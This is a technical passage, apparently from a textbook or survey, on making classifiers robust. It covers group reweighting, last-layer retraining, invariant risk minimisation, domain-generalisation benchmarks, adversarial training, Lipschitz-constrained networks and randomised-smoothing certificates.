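Drawing equally often from every group is easier than group DRO and sometimes works nearly as well. On CelebA's worst group, it reached 83.3%, against 88.9% for group DRO after fuller tuning. But it did not help on MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often appear in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. Equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

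Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time. Someone must therefore first identify the shortcut and label the training examples where it appears. Other methods infer the groups, for instance by training one network and then giving the examples it misclassifies more weight when training a second. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all of these methods still use group labels on a validation set to choose hyperparameters.

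### Retraining the last layer

Reweighting examples throughout training may be unnecessary if the network has already learned the right cue but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. A network trained on a version in which every bird was on its usual background got only 38.4% right on the worst group of the ordinary test set. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got 94% right, so it had learned to recognise the birds but gave more weight to the backgrounds.

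The finding also qualifies the experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which networks seemed to ignore everything but a simple digit. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on similar two-part images, then fitted a new last layer to the networks' internal features. In many cases the new layer could classify images by the harder cue, even though the original network had 0% accuracy on the worst group. It did much worse when the harder cue was a car or truck and the digit had matched the label in every training image.

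The repair works as follows:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small set in which all groups are equally common, preferably from examples not used in step 1.
3. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
4. Train a new last layer on the balanced set, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat step 4 on several random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

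Only the strength of the penalty needs tuning. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. CivilComments is the WILDS dataset of toxic and harmless online comments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
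| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Retraining the last layer roughly matches group DRO with far fewer group labels. Once the features have been computed, it takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even with a million images. Both methods lower average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points because shortcuts help on typical examples.

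A new last layer can only use features that the network already has. Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on repainted ImageNet pictures raised the network's shape bias to just 34.0%, far below what training the whole network on them achieved. Retraining the last layer is sensible to try first because it takes little compute, but it may not be enough when the intended cue is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

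### Looking for cues that work everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no label for the shortcut. It uses data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, and looks for features that predict the answer in the same way in all of them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective as

minimise over φ and w: Σₑ Lₑ(w∘φ)

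on condition that, for every environment e, no other last layer would do better than w on the features φ

Here φ is the part of the network that extracts features, w is the last layer, and Lₑ is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve exactly, so in practice developers minimise

Σₑ [ Lₑ(h) + α · (rate of change of Lₑ(t·h) with t, at t = 1)² ]

where h is the whole network and α sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the scores by t makes the network more or less confident. If a change in confidence would lower the loss in some environment, the rate of change there is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

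Suppose two regions supply equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, and the background matches the animal 95% of the time in one region and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses only the background does best on the pooled data with 87.5% confidence, which corresponds to a score of ln 7 ≈ 1.95. The rates of change are then

95% region: 1.95 × (0.875 − 0.95) ≈ −0.15

80% region: 1.95 × (0.875 − 0.80) ≈ +0.15

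The classifier is too cautious in one region and too confident in the other. Both rates are zero only if it ignores the background, so a large enough α removes the shortcut. If the background matched 95% of the time in both regions, 95% confidence would be right in both, and using the shortcut would incur no penalty. The method therefore requires environments in which the shortcut's reliability differs, and another cue that is equally reliable in all of them.

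The guarantees for the practical version are limited. The original theorem covers only linear classifiers and well-behaved losses, as *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) notes. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a model of non-linear data, that a classifier can use the intended cues on nearly all the training inputs, and so incur almost no penalty, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one in an environment far enough from those in training. The penalty tests the network only where there is training data, which is the weakness the method was supposed to overcome.

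### Ordinary training as the baseline

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for generalising to new domains, each tested under its own conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods, including ordinary training, under the same conditions. Their test software, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets and trains networks on all but one domain, then tests them on the one left out. For example, it might train a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test it on sketches. The researchers gave every method the same networks, the same augmentation and 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

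Carefully tuned ordinary training performed about as well as the best specialised methods. In the DomainBed results that *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) collects, ordinary training averaged 85.5% accuracy on PACS, the dataset with the four styles just mentioned. Group DRO scored 84.4%, invariant risk minimisation 83.5%, and CORAL, which makes the averages and correlations of features similar across domains, 86.2%.

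Part of the explanation is how researchers choose a method's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them, since nobody has data from the new domain in advance. A developer can compare settings on examples held back from every training domain, or leave out each training domain in turn and test on that. Choosing the settings that do best on the test domain uses information the developer would not have in practice, and many earlier papers did not report how they chose theirs.

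The result is consistent with group DRO's gain of over 40 points on CelebA because the tests differ. CelebA's training set contains blond men, but too few of them, so giving them more weight can help. DomainBed's test domain is absent from training, so there are no examples from it to reweight.

The finding has held up well. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026) reported that no alternative objective significantly beat ordinary training overall on data from phone motion sensors, and several did significantly worse. The best, an improved version of ordinary training, gained 0.8 points, which was not a significant difference.

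Published gains still shrink when other people repeat the experiments. A method called IB-ERM reportedly reached 56.4% accuracy on wildlife pictures from new camera sites. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports only 50.3% in its reproduction, against 49.0% for ordinary training.

Some gains appear only when most of the network is frozen. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduced a method that outperformed the methods it was compared with on three datasets with a frozen network. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on PACS photographs, the new method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and invariant risk minimisation 95.2%.

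Better pretrained networks have made the choice of method matter even less. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ordinary training of a single layer on top of a mid-sized CLIP model averaged 96.70% on PACS, and a method that also used information about the domain averaged 96.79%. Both are far above the 85.5% of 2020, but CLIP's web data almost certainly contained sketches, cartoons and paintings, so PACS no longer tests the model on unfamiliar styles.

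### Signs that a repair has failed

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on the worst group falls. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that adding the strong weight penalty to ordinary training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%. The worst group, blond men, makes up less than 1% of the pictures, so a 3.3-point drop in its accuracy lowers the average by only about 0.03 points.

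Accuracy on the worst group's training pictures helps to identify why the network does badly on that group. Without the strong penalty, the network got 99.9% of these pictures right because it had memorised them. It needed stronger regularisation or more pictures of that group, and extra weight alone would not have helped. With the penalty, it got only 40.4% of them right. Minimising the average loss had left many errors in this group, which is the problem that group DRO corrects.

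A remedy can also teach the network a new shortcut. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to a varied training set, accuracy on sketches of other classes fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the network had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched in training. When they instead added sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%, as this explanation predicts.

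Developers who add data for a missing condition should include examples of every label. If a hospital's new scanner supplies only scans of sick patients, the network can learn to diagnose illness by recognising the scanner. After the repair, developers should repeat the cue-swapping tests on cues that the repair did not target. They should also keep all data from at least one condition, such as one hospital or camera, out of both training and tuning so they can test on it.

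## Training on the worst small changes

Varied data and reweighting do little against an attacker who searches for the most damaging small change to an input. In adversarial training, the developer runs that search before every update and trains the network on the altered inputs. This is the most widely studied defence against small perturbations, but it takes far more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

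### The min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced each example's loss with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause:

minimise over the weights w: average over examples of [ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, the developer alternates between them:

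1. Take a batch of examples with their correct labels.
2. Attack each example using the network's current weights, usually with PGD from a random starting point.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered batch and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed.
4. Update the weights, discard the altered examples and move on to the next batch.

The attack has to start again each time because a perturbation that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. At the true maximum, the gradient with the perturbation held fixed still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Networks built from max(0, ·) are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss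 still fell steadily in the experiments.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a seven-step attack, with steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The same design scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Network size also mattered. Some small networks that could learn the task from unaltered images gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

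### The cost of the attack

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to get the gradient. With ten attack steps per update, adversarial training needs eleven pairs of passes where ordinary training needs one. The ratio of computation is a little lower, because an attack step doesn't calculate gradients for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put it at nine.

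A rough count also gives about nine times the computation of an ordinary update. An ordinary update takes about three units: one for the forward pass, one to carry the gradient back through the layers, and one for the gradients of the weights. Each of the ten attack steps needs only the first two, so together they take 20 units. The method that Bartoldson and colleagues used also compares each altered image with the original and learns from both, which adds about seven units, for a total of about 27.

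Using a one-step attack would avoid most of this computation, but the training can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with several one-step attacks and tested it with AutoAttack. The table compares the fast gradient sign method with the study's own variant, which uses a different norm to choose the step.

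| Perturbation limit | Plain step, clean | Plain step, robust | Variant, clean | Variant, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% | 89.02% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% | 85.71% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% | 79.81% | 42.43% |

When the limit on perturbation size is small, the loss is nearly linear within it, so a single step lands close to the worst perturbation. When the limit is larger, the network can learn to resist only that particular step. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it doesn't show up in clean accuracy. Starting from a random point only postpones the failure to a larger limit. The network kept 35.77% robust accuracy at 8/255 but none at 10/255. Testing robustness also requires a strong attack. At 8/255, one variant had 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, nine points more than under AutoAttack.

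### Choosing the settings

The perturbation limit matters most. In the table, raising it from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the variant's clean accuracy by nine points. The limit should cover the changes an attacker might make without altering what the image shows. If each pixel value can move by more than half its range, the attacker can turn every picture the same grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

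The norm determines which changes the network learns to resist. There should be enough steps that adding more hardly raises the loss, and together they should be able to cross the allowed set. Seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 14/255, well over the limit of 8/255.

A developer can also set how much clean accuracy counts. A widely used loss called TRADES does this with a separate term for each aim:

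loss = cross-entropy on the unaltered input + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The KL divergence is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for both versions of the input, and it grows as they differ. A larger β puts more weight on stability. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that raising β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under a ten-step attack from 43.7% to 48.6%, while clean accuracy fell by only half a point. On a reduced version of ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and did not improve robustness. β therefore has to be tuned for each task.

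### How the best networks do

Papers on robust networks rarely report what an ordinary network of the same design would score. *VanillaBench* adds this comparison for 186 networks from the RobustBench ranking. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, across all the robust networks in each test.

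| Test and perturbation limit | Most robust network, clean | Most robust network, robust | Loss against same or similar design | Loss against same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum change 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, maximum change 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

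The 17.5-point loss on CIFAR-100 is probably an overestimate. For the most robust network there, *VanillaBench* assumes that a similar ordinary network would score 95.34%, the figure it uses for that design on CIFAR-10. The 14.0-point figure avoids such substitutes, though it comes from only ten networks. In other ways, the comparison may understate the loss in accuracy, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the first row had extra training data and some of the ordinary scores come from old training recipes.

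The four most robust networks all use MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024), an add-on applied after adversarial training. It calculates the mean of each internal channel over the training set and replaces any value close to that mean with the mean itself. Small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. But the operation is flat near the mean, so no gradient passes through it there, and flat operations have caused gradient-based attacks to fail before. AutoAttack partly guards against this problem because it includes one attack that needs no gradients, but an attack designed for MeanSparse could still cancel the 1.6-point gain.

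The 75.28% record on CIFAR-10 seems to have stood since 2024. On ImageNet, two networks outside the ranking do much better than the 62.12% in the table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% robust accuracy.

### Extra and generated images

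Schmidt and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks can resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, on CIFAR-10. Combined with TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and shrank the accuracy gap between training and test images from 43 to 26 points. Combined with standard adversarial training, it narrowed the gap but did not improve robust test accuracy.

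Training on more images also helps. RobustBench lists a 2019 network trained with additional unlabelled images at 59.53% on CIFAR-10. Researchers then turned to generative models, which can produce as many labelled images as the developer can pay for. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images for the network that reached 73.71%, mixing in one real image for every seven generated ones. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

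To find out how far this could go, they trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better generated images lower both E and B. When the images are good, the fit recommends increasing N and D at about the same rate, so 100 times the computation should buy roughly ten times the weights and ten times the images. Earlier work had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same computation as the previous record, a network with 79 million weights beat one with 267 million by about a point.

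The same fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The record network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. These figures are enormous extrapolations from a single family of network designs, so the exact values are unreliable, but closing the gap by scaling up current methods would clearly take a huge amount of computation.

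Some of the remaining error may come from invalid test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. They judged 727 invalid because neither the people nor GPT-4 could reliably identify the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the perturbation had produced what looked like an object of another class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. People would score about 96.5%, assuming they correctly classified every image that the network did. This estimate favours people because the attack targeted the network, but the gap is still large.

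*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* made adversarial training on a larger dataset practical by doing most of it on small images. The network, with about a billion weights, trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, then 45 million at higher resolutions. The training attacks used only two or three steps.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. In its example, the label y is +1 or −1. The first input number equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

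Let d be 3,072 and η be 3/√d, or about 0.054. A classifier that averages the weak numbers is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts each of them by 2η, about 0.11, they point to the wrong class just as strongly, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first number gets 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have the best of both:

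robust accuracy ≤ 0.95/0.05 × clean error = 19 × clean error

At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, because the shifted weak numbers of a +1 example look exactly like those of a real −1 example. The classifier can get the attacked example right only by following the first number over the rest, so it will also misclassify real −1 examples whose first number is wrong. The first number points to a different label than the rest in 95% of attacked examples but only 5% of real ones, so each point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy, even with unlimited data.

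Yang and colleagues reply that real images of different classes are well separated. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, choosing the class that contains the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate. It is also robust to any perturbation smaller than r, because the perturbed input stays less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. However, this rule requires knowing every possible image of each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no such guarantee on new images.

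The measured distances between images also don't settle whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because two images count as far apart if they differ enough in just one of their 3,072 numbers. In a sample of 50,000 from the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the closest pair with opposite labels would typically differ by about 3.8 in some number, which is 35 times the attacker's limit. Yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on that data.

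A better objection is that the attack can change the correct answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attacker in a two-number version of the example doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In the version with 3,072 weak numbers, a typical attacked +1 input is millions of times more likely to have come from the −1 class, even when the first number is right, so an ideal observer would change the answer too. People still recognise most of the altered photographs, so enough evidence must survive the attack. The invalid CIFAR-10 images are the exception, and the theorem's logic does seem to apply to them.

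The history of the benchmark also suggests that much of the loss of clean accuracy comes from current methods. Between 2017 and 2024, the clean accuracy of the best robust networks rose from 87.3% to 93.7%, and their robust accuracy rose from about 45% to 73.7%. One hybrid in *VanillaBench*, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes within 4.3 points of the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training can even raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce, as Tsipras and colleagues found on MNIST. These results don't prove that the loss can be eliminated, and a developer who adopts adversarial training today should expect to lose some clean accuracy.

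### Protection against other changes

Training against one norm gives only partial protection against others. The ImageNet network of Wang and colleagues kept 70.4% accuracy under a limit on Euclidean length, but only 46.7% under a limit on the sum of all the changes. The network's design affects how well training protects against other kinds of perturbation. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first stage of image transformers, which cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness to the kind of perturbation used in training, and to other kinds even more.

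Resistance to tiny changes does not ensure resistance to larger ones, and it can come with greater dependence on a shortcut. The perturbation-trained ResNet-50 lost twice as much accuracy as an ordinary one when the backgrounds of its images changed.

### Robust networks and human categories

Earlier tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave some reason to hope that robust networks would classify images more as people do. Researchers made images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested robust networks against one another.

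They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and made images that a pair of them would confidently classify differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They searched through the inputs of an image generator instead of editing pixels, so that the images contained object-like shapes. They made three images for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people each judged 168 images by choosing between the two labels, so every image had ten judgments.

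On the images made to target it, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over all four networks had to be 50%, because the two targeted networks always gave opposite answers and so exactly one of them agreed with each person. The figures near 50% are therefore not as bad as they sound, but they do show that no network was consistently closer to people than its rivals. According to the study's simulations, a network that matched human judgment could have scored about 86%.

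The fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The answers of networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people's significantly more often.

The mismatch doesn't contradict the networks' robustness scores, because adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of its training images, and these generated images lie well outside that range. All 21 networks were adversarially trained, so the study cannot show whether the training moved them closer to human judgment or further from it. Testing normally trained versions of the same designs on the 1,008 images would show which.

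## Building networks with a guaranteed limit on sensitivity

An adversarially trained network may withstand every known attack and still fail against a new one. A certificate rules this out for a particular input, because it is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size, the certified radius, can change the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network gets right and that have a proof covering every allowed perturbation. Solvers can produce these proofs for fairly small networks, but two other methods work on networks large enough for ImageNet. One limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, and the other takes a vote over the network's answers on many noisy copies of the input.

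### How a Lipschitz constant gives a certificate

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves its list of scores by at most L · ‖δ‖. The answer changes only when another class catches up with the leading one, so the margin between the top two scores determines how much movement the answer can survive. For Euclidean lengths, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the rule

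certified radius = margin / (L · √2)

Suppose L is 1 and the top two scores are 0.90 and 0.40, a margin of 0.50. The shortest way to close the gap is to lower the top score by 0.25 and raise the other by 0.25, which moves the list of scores by √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.50/√2 ≈ 0.35. Because L is 1, the input has to move at least as far, so no smaller perturbation can change the answer. The certificate takes a single forward pass, which already produces the scores. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, covers the general rule for other norms. If a perturbation is measured by its largest change to any single input value, the divisor is 2 instead of √2, and L must refer to that norm.

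A useful value for L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper limit, but for AlexNet this limit was about 790,000. Even with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 0.000009. The smallest possible change to a stored image is one brightness step in one pixel value. This change has a length of 0.0039, more than 400 times the radius, so the certificate would cover no other stored image.

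The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. For example, one layer might multiply one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Ten such pairs in sequence would still have a true constant of 1, but the product would be 10²⁰.

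### Layers that preserve length

Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so its constant is exactly 1, as is the constant of any product of orthogonal matrices. The functions applied between the matrices must not magnify changes either. The usual max(0, ·) meets this condition but sets all negative values to zero, so designers often prefer functions that keep more of the signal, such as the absolute value.

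An ordinary gradient step would turn an orthogonal matrix into one that is not orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the matrix towards orthogonality during training. It rarely gets all the way there, so the limit is not strict.
- Parameterisation trains an unrestricted matrix θ and calculates W from it, for example as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. The extra calculation slows down every training step.
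- Manifold optimisation starts from an orthogonal matrix and changes the update rule so that every step ends at another orthogonal matrix.

A known Lipschitz constant L guarantees little if the margin, the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, is tiny. The loss therefore also has to encourage large margins. One option is max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin), which is zero only when the margin is large enough to guarantee that no input change smaller than ε alters the prediction.

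### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used manifold optimisation to train networks with one and two billion weights. The earlier Lipschitz networks in their ImageNet comparison had at most 86 million. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by another orthogonal matrix:

W ← W · exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A

The matrix A depends on the gradient and the learning rate. Its exact exponential takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of the series, such as I + A + A²/2, are accurate enough. Small errors still build up, so once per epoch the training software replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

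Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned filters. Each block shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, some in each of the four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. It then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

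The table gives certified accuracy at several Euclidean radii. The radii 0.14 and 0.42 are 36/255 and 108/255.

| Test and network | Clean | Certified, 0.14 | Certified, 0.42 | Certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million weights, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion weights, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
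| ImageNet, 2 billion weights, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

At radius 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt's gain is large, since the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. At radius 0.14, the reported gain of three points shrinks to half a point against BRONet, an 86-million-weight network that reached 40.7% when it also trained on generated images. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet and might improve with them, as it did on CIFAR-10, where enlarging the network without extra images had raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

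These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports cases where a formally verified program issued a certificate that rounding made false. Someone who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual radii. Murray's repair keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. Rounding deserves attention in LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits.

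### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.

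If the winning class gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, the smoothed answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, the original classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and the perturbation moves the cloud straight towards it. If 90% of the cloud is on the winning side, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is a distance of 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The vote changes only when the centre crosses the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other classifier with the same vote shares lets a shorter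 perturbation change the vote. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

The noise in this method guarantees a known Lipschitz bound, as the orthogonal layers in LipNeXt do by design. Whatever network is used, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share is a function of the input with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

### The price of sampling

Nobody can calculate a deep network's vote shares exactly, so the certificate relies on a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to estimate its share. They replace the estimate with a cautious lower limit and assume the runner-up gets all the other votes. If the winner gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower limit is 89.7% and the radius is 0.63. With 90 votes out of 100, the lower limit would be 77.5% and the radius only 0.38. If the lower limit is 50% or less,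 the method abstains. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ.

On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, computing one certificate took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Giving an answer without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the method abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by pushing the vote close to a tie.

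The lower limit also has a 0.1% chance of being too high, in which case the certified radius may be too large. Over a million images, this allows up to about 1,000 false certificates. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and argue that a lower error rate would require many more copies. In the example with 90,000 votes, however, a developer can reduce the chance to one in a million, though never to zero, without extra copies, and the radius shrinks only from 0.632 to 0.628.

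The original network also has to recognise noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.5. It scored 63.4% when trained on noisy images and 8.4% when trained without them. More noise allows larger radii but hides more detail. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network had 67% clean accuracy with noise of 0.25 and 44% with noise of 1.

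Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided retraining by denoising each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. One denoising step worked better than the many steps such a generator normally takes, perhaps because each further step adds noise and destroys information about the original. On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, 14 points higher than any earlier method. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, later adapted the denoising to each input and reported gains in both clean and certified accuracy.

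### Faster certificates

*RRISE* (2026) describes some methods that save computation by using fewer copies for easy images or by reusing results from related classifiers. Two other methods, both from 2026, save much more computation but give weaker guarantees.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) introduces ProxC, which replaces most certificates with a quick test. The developer runs the full procedure on a few hundred unlabelled images, then sets a confidence threshold that images without a certificate rarely pass. For each new image, the network classifies one noisy copy, and the answer is accepted if the network's confidence exceeds the threshold. The label still comes from a vote over 50 other noisy copies, so each image takes 51 forward passes instead of 2,000.

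On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ProxC's certified accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing of the same ResNet-50. At radius 0.5, the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. Running full smoothing whenever the quick test rejects an image recovers the lost certificates, but this takes an average of 829 passes at radius 0.14.

ProxC guarantees only that, for at most 5% of inputs on average, the test accepts an answer that an attacker has changed. This average covers images from normal use, and the error rate can be higher for particular classes. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could concentrate on those classes. ProxC is therefore better suited to screening large datasets than to a face-recognition door lock.

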